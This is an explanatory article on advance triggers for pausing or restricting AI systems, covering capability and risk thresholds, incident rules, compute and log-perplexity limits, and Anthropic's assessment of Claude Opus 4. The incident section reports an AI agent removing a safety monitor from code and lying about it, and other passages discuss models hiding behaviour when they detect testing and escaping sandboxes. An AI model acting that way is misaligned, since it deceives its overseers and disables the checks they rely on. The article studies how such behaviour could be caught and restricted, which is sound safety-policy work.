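# Triggers agreed in advance for pausing or restricting AI systems

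## What an advance trigger is and what problem it is meant to solve

An advance trigger is a rule, set before the evidence arrives, that specifies what finding about an AI system will lead to what restriction on it. For instance, a company might announce that if one of its models can guide a beginner through building a biological weapon, the company will withhold it until there are safeguards that prevent such use. Several of the largest AI developers have published such rules since 2023, and some governments have encouraged them to.

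Advance triggers address a practical problem, which is that test results on AI models usually have more than one sensible interpretation. Suppose a new model outscores trained biologists on a set of laboratory questions. A safety researcher who expected such abilities takes the score as a warning. A product manager with a launch date to meet replies that the model has probably memorised similar questions from its training data, which does happen. A low score would not have settled the argument either, because a better prompt or further training might have brought out an ability that the testers missed. People with different stakes and prior beliefs can each find a respectable reason to discount a result they dislike, and their disagreement delays any restriction.

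Governments have the same argument on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. During the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, the AI policy publication Transformer argued that many of the people calling for "evidence-based" policy doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks at all, and that the proof they wanted was hard to distinguish from an actual catastrophe.

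The proposed remedy is for the developer, and ideally its critics and a regulator, to agree before anyone runs the test on which result would call for which restriction. Nobody yet knows whom the result will hurt, so nobody has much reason to bend the standard. A company writing its own rule is only partly ignorant, because it knows its own products are at stake, though not when or how badly. Besides settling what the evidence means, a trigger is meant to bind the developer. The developer will face stronger temptations later, when a rival's launch is in the news and it has already spent a large sum on training, than on the day it writes the rule.

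A rule can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested that developers include an exception in case incautious rivals race ahead. A developer that has exhausted other ways of restraining those rivals could in some scenarios carry on, provided it tells its staff, its board and the state authorities that it is using the exception and that its work is no longer safe. The restriction then lapses even though everyone agrees about what the evidence means. A provision like this, which makes a developer's restriction depend on what its rivals do, is called a *competitor clause*.

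The opposite failure is a firm duty that depends on a condition nobody can check with confidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bound itself to write a detailed argument about the risks of misaligned behaviour once a model crossed a certain threshold in automating AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The duty was in force throughout, but Anthropic had no settled way to tell whether it applied. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, under a separate promise.

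### The parts of a trigger

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one such rule in detail, and its example can be used to name the parts of any trigger. An *if-then commitment*, in Karnofsky's account, has the form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays its work until they are. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR define and argue for the idea in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant because he is arguing for rules that companies write for themselves.

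His example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Only a small share of people know how to make a given weapon of this kind, and few of them would want to. By answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, the model would give any determined user the help that only specialists can now provide.

Karnofsky calls the *observation* that sets off the rule a tripwire. Most company policies call it a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which a response is due. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, "for instance, greater than 10 percent", of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky has in mind a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He leaves open how much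 damage counts as catastrophic, though he gives the losses from Covid-19 as one point of reference, and he put off tripwires for other dangers to a later paper. A developer could also write the condition as a *risk threshold*, a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm, both of which depend on the state of the world as well as on the model. Some companies look at *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose.

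The most direct test would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that test, so Karnofsky describes several weaker substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a pathogen that does not spread between people. This is informative but slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over Slack. This gives no information about any actual model, but it shows where in the process advice helps most, and the transcripts can supply questions for automated tests. The weakest substitutes are plain question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote and are much easier than advising a real weapons project.

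When a test is far easier than the real task, a developer can argue from a poor result that the danger is still some way off, but can conclude much less from a good one. Anthropic faced this problem with its Claude 3 models. According to company documentation that Karnofsky quotes, it had found it hard to define strict pass and fail criteria, so it set a low threshold. A model that passed it would have prompted a discussion with experts about whether the model was dangerous or the threshold too cautious, which is the kind of argument that triggers are meant to prevent. On some experimental tests of biological design, the new model did worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it might not have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (*evaluation awareness*), and Bengio,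 Clare and colleagues report that this has become more common.

A *pre-registered interpretation* would deal with such cases by stating in writing beforehand what each possible result will be taken to show. It most needs to cover doubtful results. Under a *rule-in standard*, the restriction is due only once someone has shown that the model reached the threshold. Under a *rule-out standard*, it is due unless the developer can show that the model has not. Karnofsky leans towards caution and suggests a buffer, so that the response begins when tests indicate that the model is near the tripwire. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a buffer that would cover a sixfold increase. A year later, it conceded that its techniques could not predict such a margin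 with confidence.

The *response* in the weapons example is to restrict both deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Both restrictions are necessary because people have found ways to talk models out of their refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. To check the deployment safeguards, Karnofsky would have a team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, try to break them, and certify the safeguards only if the testers fail. A fuller method is a *safety case*, a structured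 argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

A trigger needs a *decider*, the person or body that declares the threshold has been reached and orders the response. Karnofsky's example could suit a company or a regulator, and he expects that in the long run the scheme will need outside auditors and the force of law. Anthropic's 2023 policy was more specific and relied mainly on employees of the company, which would bear any losses from the response. It put one employee in charge of carrying out the commitments, with quarterly reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. If a model overshot the next danger level during training, a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete the weights.

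The last part is the *revision rule*, which sets out who may change the trigger and how. Any sensible policy needs one. In 2023 Anthropic did not try to define its higher danger levels, because it thought such definitions would almost certainly not last, and it compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It required board approval for any change, after consultation with the Trust, and promised to publish changes before acting on them. It also expected that it might loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. But whoever can revise a rule can also release the developer from it, so the rule binds the developer only as far as the power to revise it is limited. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Karnofsky, by then at the company, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling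 Policy v3* that outsiders could easily have had the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise its commitments.

### Origin

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general account of such policies, but Anthropic credited the framework to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, as METR was then called. METR said a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, it asked that changes to the policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". METR covered how to interpret evaluation results under limits, rather than under a separate heading, by asking which observations would indicate danger.

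That November, Anthropic's chief executive presented the policy to governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) explained why a company would want conditional rules. He argued that the general improvement of AI models is predictable but the arrival of a particular skill is not, as if each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous power that its makers had not planned.

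*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) applied the idea to public policy. It called for government measures that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain capability milestones. It also asked the major companies to set out if-then commitments, tied to "red-line capabilities", to cover the period until regulation was ready. In later usage, a *red line* is more often a behaviour, capability or use that someone wants ruled out for every developer, usually through governments.

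From the start, some people doubted that advance triggers would bind developers. *Taking control* (2023), a report offered as input to the same UK summit, argued that responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments would not be enough, and that developers should have to produce affirmative evidence of safety. METR also expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and in October 2023 it edited its page after readers worried that it was presenting them as a good substitute for regulation.

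A developer's published policy of thresholds and responses is now called a *frontier safety framework*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They say it is uncertain how well these frameworks work, partly because there are still few outside checks on whether companies comply.

### Why the rules are conditional

Karnofsky favors if-then commitments because they require little if the danger never comes. People who expect AI that can advise on weapons to appear next year should welcome the commitment because important safeguards will soon follow, while those who expect it in the distant future, or never, have to do little beyond running tests. Both groups can sign the same document without settling their disagreement about the future of AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make a similar case for regulation, with strict requirements that take effect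 if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

This is an attractive bargain, but waiting costs more than it seems to. The better tests are expensive and safeguards take years to build, so a company that means to keep its word has to start spending before anything has happened. Amodei told the summit that several Anthropic teams had already had to expand their hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next danger level. Karnofsky counts such planning among the benefits, though a sceptic about the danger might well see it as a drawback.

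The larger difficulty is that the bargain depends on accurate tests. METR promised that development would halt in the dangerous cases and continue in the others "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Bengio, Hinton and colleagues hold that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they ask for large safety margins. With a large margin, some harmless models will set off the trigger, and sceptics will have to accept restrictions over a danger they never believed in. With a small margin, everyone else bears a greater risk that a dangerous model will be missed. Karnofsky grants that people who think the risks are huge and imminent will probably never find the framework cautious enough. He also limits its scope to dangers that a developer can prevent in advance, which leaves out harms that build up through many small incidents.

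When he wrote, even the best models seemed far from the tripwire. By 2025, several developers had announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. When a developer could not rule out a crossed threshold, it applied the restriction while the model's actual ability was still uncertain.

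## What observation sets the trigger off

What a developer has agreed to watch for partly determines how much of that uncertainty it faces. It can watch what a model can do, how much harm the model is likely to cause, what the model has done, or how far AI has advanced in general. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that the companies with published thresholds had all defined them by what a model can do.

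### Capabilities

In 2024 Google's framework had a threshold for models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes both as wording that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Two people could agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether its help was "meaningful". This vagueness matters more as models improve and begin to pass the easy tests.

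Karnofsky also notes that the companies had not explained how they chose their thresholds. He does not blame them, since thorough research might have taken years, but he proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. There must be a plausible account of how a model with the capability would endanger society. The danger must be hard to mitigate, because a developer can adopt an easy fix at once, without a conditional commitment. Without mitigation, the potential damage must be very high, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the capability must be specific enough to guide test design. Finally, the capability must be one that could arrive fairly soon.

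The damage test excludes a lot. A model that helped criminals commit large-scale fraud would probably not meet it, because banks would respond to the first incidents by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same AI.

To meet the requirement about test design, Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has crossed the tripwire. Researchers can design cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires, and a model that fails those is probably below the tripwire.

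He arrived at six candidates after talking to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and specialists in dangerous capabilities:

- Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the case he had worked through in his earlier paper.
- Raising the chemical or biological weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states to the level of a well-funded team of top experts as of 2023. Karnofsky's precedent for a test is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.
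- Bringing a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations up to the standard of the top intelligence services. In the test, specialists of the kind such a state employs would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part.
- Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities. Vulnerability researchers would get early access to the model, and the question would be how much faster they worked.
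- Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective. An expert would build a campaign around the model, and a randomised experiment would compare its cost per changed vote with that of traditional methods such as television advertising.
- Doing all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar cost, or otherwise making AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024.

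Karnofsky says some of these tripwires pass his tests better than others. He thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost an estimated $10 billion, and attacks like it would have to become much more common to justify heavy restrictions. The persuasion tripwire has a different problem. If companies forbid political uses of a very persuasive model, people willing to break the rules or steal the model gain an advantage, so in some cases the best response might be to allow such uses widely instead of restricting them.

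The tripwire for AI research has the widest consequences. The top research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each when Karnofsky wrote, and he estimated that a model able to replace them could have the effect of adding hundreds of thousands of people. Progress might then become so fast that the other dangerous capabilities arrived with little notice. This tripwire is also difficult to test for, because it can take months to tell whether a research project was any good. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic had already found this with its own research-automation threshold.

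### Estimated risk

A model with a dangerous ability may cause no harm if malicious people cannot get access to it or if society has improved its defences. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. A risk threshold also takes that likelihood into account.

Other industries have long used such rules. In American aviation, failures "which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk lies between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would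 be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template with the numbers left blank: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

Risk thresholds let a company compare different dangers. It can estimate the expected deaths or financial losses from a cyberattack and from a pathogen, and notice if it is being much stricter about one than the other. With capability thresholds alone, it might accept far more risk from a persuasive model than from an autonomous one without realising it. Setting the acceptable level of risk before seeing the estimate also makes it harder for the company to rationalise a high one.

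A company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, and the weak evidence gives it plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues explain that there is little data from past incidents, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters and for dangers that nobody has thought of. Researchers also don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and which targets are vulnerable. Dividing the work could partly help. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate.

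Even a perfect risk estimate wouldn't settle how much risk to accept, and existing rules give little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and jurisdiction. It also matters how many hazards each limit covers. The American space industry once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. A company that split a danger into more categories but kept the old limit for each would allow more total risk.

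Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk for dangers that already exist without AI, but it is unclear what baseline that risk should be measured against. If every company's baseline includes the models it expects from its competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

They propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models, which trace how a model's abilities and other risk factors could lead to harm. It uses these to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and those safeguards become the required response. The company then relies primarily on tests of ability, whose results are much less uncertain than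 estimates of risk. Karnofsky's damage test works roughly this way. It is a crude risk threshold that uses "nontrivial" and "substantial" instead of probabilities, and he used it to choose capabilities.

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. A company might keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too loose if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brings large benefits. If a model's estimated risk exceeds a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, rather than stop. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it loses much of the benefit of agreeing on a trigger in advance. The company would still weigh the estimate against its other concerns, which Koessler and colleagues expect to include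 whether a rival is about to release a similar model.

### Behaviour and incidents

A trigger can also depend on something a model has done. For example, a developer might promise to suspend any model that disables a monitor or escapes from its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs) until engineers have found the cause. The EU AI Act has a milder rule, under which the model can stay in use after an incident. Koessler and colleagues summarize it as requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "track, document, and report serious incidents".

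When a trigger is set off by something a model has already done, evaluators don't have to extrapolate from a test. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent running on its model GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. If that account is right, nobody has to estimate whether such a model could undermine its own supervision. If an evaluator had shown only that the model was capable of this, they would still have to argue about how likely it was to happen.

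The company thresholds of mid-2024 nevertheless described abilities, as do all six of Karnofsky's candidates. Part of the reason is that he treats a plan for preventing and detecting "rogue" behaviour as one of the safeguards a developer should have ready by the time a model can automate AI research. A deceptive act would then be evidence that a safeguard had failed. He also suggests a possible further tripwire for "evasion of oversight", but by this he means skill at evading it.

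The more important reason is that conditional commitments are meant for safeguards that take years to prepare, and after an incident it is too late to start. With biological weapons, the first clear incident could be the catastrophe the safeguards were meant to prevent.

Whether an incident rule is triggered also depends on how closely a company checks its agents' behavior. A developer that reads its agents' logs will find more lies and escapes than one that doesn't, so it would suspend its models more often and would have a reason to stop reading. Incidents are also hard to define. An agent may delete a monitor because the monitor was causing an error, and its false report may be a mistake. When agents carry out millions of actions, the rule has to specify whether a single incident is enough to trigger it or whether incidents are tolerated up to a certain rate.

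A clean record in testing proves little, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that this evaluation awareness could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. It could equally hide a tendency to deceive.

These are good reasons not to rely on incidents alone, but they do not justify leaving incidents out. Removing a monitor may do no damage and still show that worse is possible. Koessler and colleagues want companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve their risk estimates. A developer could also write a near miss into its policy as a reason to stop and investigate.

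### General progress

The remaining approach is to act when a chosen measure of overall AI progress reaches a certain value. Governments have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. A US executive order in force in mid-2024 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26.

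A developer can forecast compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, and ability is only a rough guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for closer examination. Compute can also mislead. According to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. A rule based on pretraining compute alone would have treated GPT-5 as less worrying than its predecessor.

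On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that argued for measuring what pretraining achieves. His measure is *log-perplexity*, the average error that a model makes in predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, researchers take text that they kept out of its training, note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed, and average the negative logarithms over all n tokens:

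L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The score would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gave each one a probability of one half. Lower scores are better. Machine-learning researchers also call this score the cross-entropy loss.

Pachocki's figures come from a dataset drawn from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could converse fluently. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, the typical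 probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4, 47 percent at 0.76, and about 50 percent between 0.68 and 0.70.

He favors watching this number because tests of particular abilities go out of date. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, and nobody may have thought to test for a new ability. Since he believes that surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, he expects a measure of pretraining to stay informative. It would also show a sudden advance if AI systems began making discoveries about pretraining itself, which he considers conceivable as soon as 2027. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to pause when they reach them until they can monitor AI better.

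The weakness of such a limit is that nobody knows which abilities will appear beyond it. Pachocki grants that he could not predict the abilities that appeared at each value, and he does not know what will appear at 0.68. Karnofsky's first test for a tripwire was a plausible account of the danger, which a perplexity limit lacks. People would have to agree to stop because the last few steps brought surprises. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the next surprise will be dangerous.

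Pachocki lists four caveats himself. Developers train on different mixtures of data and use different evaluation datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, the score will fall more slowly and each small drop will represent a larger gain in ability, so limits set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large gains between them.

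For a trigger, the most damaging omission is later training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A trigger set slightly below GPT-4's score might not have gone off for most of that period. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is highly useful, but he questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since most things about AI models have been improving at once.

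Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models make the same total error of 200 on the same file, but one company's software cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. The first model's error per token is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00, a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

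Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is comparable to OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its dataset. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the file and so does not depend on the number of tokens. They would also need different evaluation datasets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

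People already disagree about what OpenAI's figures mean. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found from the scores of 13 models that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which is very little time to prepare safeguards.

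One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks it more likely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the fixes and two years of accumulated research arrived together. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

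A limit on the score itself would apply whichever explanation is right. A model can cross Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research in two ways, one of which is to speed up progress dramatically. So people who accepted every figure on the graph could still disagree about whether a model had done that.

### How the four compare

| Observation | Closeness to harm | Ease of measurement | Comparability across developers | Warning given |
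|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fairly close, though harm also depends on users and defences | Simple tests are cheap; realistic ones are slow and expensive | Good if developers run the same tests with equal effort | Moderate, if the threshold leaves a margin |
| Estimated risk | Closest in principle, since the rule is about harm itself | Very hard, with little data to go on | Common units, but estimates vary with the assessor | Potentially long, if the forecast is sound |
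| Behaviour or incident | Very close, and sometimes the harm itself | Easy to count once found, but easy to miss | Poor, because some developers look harder than others | Little, except from near misses |
| General progress | Distant | Easy for the developer | Good for compute; poor for log-perplexity without shared data and a common unit | Long for compute, less for log-perplexity; neither identifies the danger |

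One policy can use these observations for different purposes. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to decide which models need scrutiny, risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds, and capability tests to decide when safeguards are needed. Log-perplexity could also help decide which models need scrutiny, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to some extra testing. Incidents can expose mistakes in the rest of the policy. If a model that tested below every threshold later disables its monitor, either the test missed something or the threshold was in the wrong place.

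## How a test result becomes a verdict

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A developer instead picks a test that stands in for the threshold, scores the model, compares the score with a cut-off, allows a margin for error and declares a verdict. Companies were choosing thresholds while still looking for ways to test for them. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that companies writing their policies often asked METR which tests could serve as proxies for each capability (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*).

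Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, illustrates the steps well because the company published many of its cut-offs along with the scores.

### From the threshold to the cut-off

Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters on dangerous biological requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

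Whether a model "helps" depends on the baseline it is compared with. Anthropic compared its models with the tools available in 2023. Its first policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid what Anthropic called a "race to the bottom".

The closest proxy for the threshold was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Nobody did any laboratory work, and Anthropic admitted it was not sure how uplift in such a test translates into real-world uplift.

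Plans scored an average of 25 percent in the control group, 42 percent in the group using Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent in the group using Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. The groups were small, and the company gave a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. Within those margins, the uplift from Opus 4 could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times. Every participant made critical failures, so neither model would have shown an uplift if Deloitte had counted only plans without them.

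The verdict can also depend on how a developer counts repeated attempts. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers out of 30 attempts scored 0.81. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. On its long virology tasks, however, Anthropic scored the model on the best of five attempts.

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times in the planning trial would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached 5 times, because the control group averaged 25 percent and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times that.

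The other tests had their own cut-offs, and the results pointed in different directions:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
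| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Nearing human level |

Anthropic discounted some of these results. It considered the image questions saturated because its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts, and it had released that model with ordinary safeguards. It also thought the knowledge questions were unreliable because people had to grade the answers by hand. Both judgements are reasonable, but another assessor could have decided differently. All three models would have crossed the threshold under a rule that required passing any one test, but none would have under a rule that required passing every test.

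### The margin for error

A developer tests its models only occasionally, and the models can improve between tests. The cut-off therefore has to be low enough that a model which barely passes as safe will still be safe at the next test.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer between the warning threshold and the dangerous level. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The warning test should then be positive from 100 units. A model at 99 units passes. Its next test comes at 396 units and gives a warning while the model is still below 600. If the developer had waited for an eightfold increase, the next test would have come at 792 units, after the model became dangerous.

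Models also improve without more training compute, through fine-tuning and better tools, so Anthropic's first policy also required a test every three months. The company later changed this to six months of accumulated improvements, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, called the change a weakening. If models improve at a steady rate, twice as much unmeasured improvement can build up in six months as in three, so the same protection would require a lower cut-off. But testing twice as often does little good if the test misses the same ability each time.

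The 2023 policy also included a margin for abilities that the testers had failed to draw out. A model counted as having a dangerous capability if further training and better prompting could draw it out for less than 1 percent of the model's total training cost.

These margins were stated as numbers. When Claude Opus 4 launched, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that had taken effect that month instead required the company to determine that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. The company therefore had to judge how far was sufficient as part of reaching its verdict.

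### Rule-out and rule-in

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A *rule-out* test is easy enough that failing it almost certainly means the model lacks the dangerous capability. A *rule-in* test is hard enough that passing it almost certainly means the model has the capability. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with human participants and are much harder to run, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

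Many models near a threshold will pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones, and the verdict then depends on the burden of proof. The developer restricts such a model under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard.

Anthropic had adopted a rule-out standard. When it launched Claude Opus 4, it explained that it had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not determine this for Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had done so for any model. Besides the higher scores, some outside testers had reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if further study showed they were unnecessary. But the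 rule, as Anthropic described it, required the safeguards for as long as the doubt remained.

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion, which the published cut-offs don't fully explain. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 50 and 80 percent on both virology tasks, a range that was supposed to require additional evaluation, but Anthropic noted that it was still below the rule-in cut-off and released it with ordinary safeguards. Expert testers also found it similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the verdict may well have been right, but the cut-offs alone didn't determine it.

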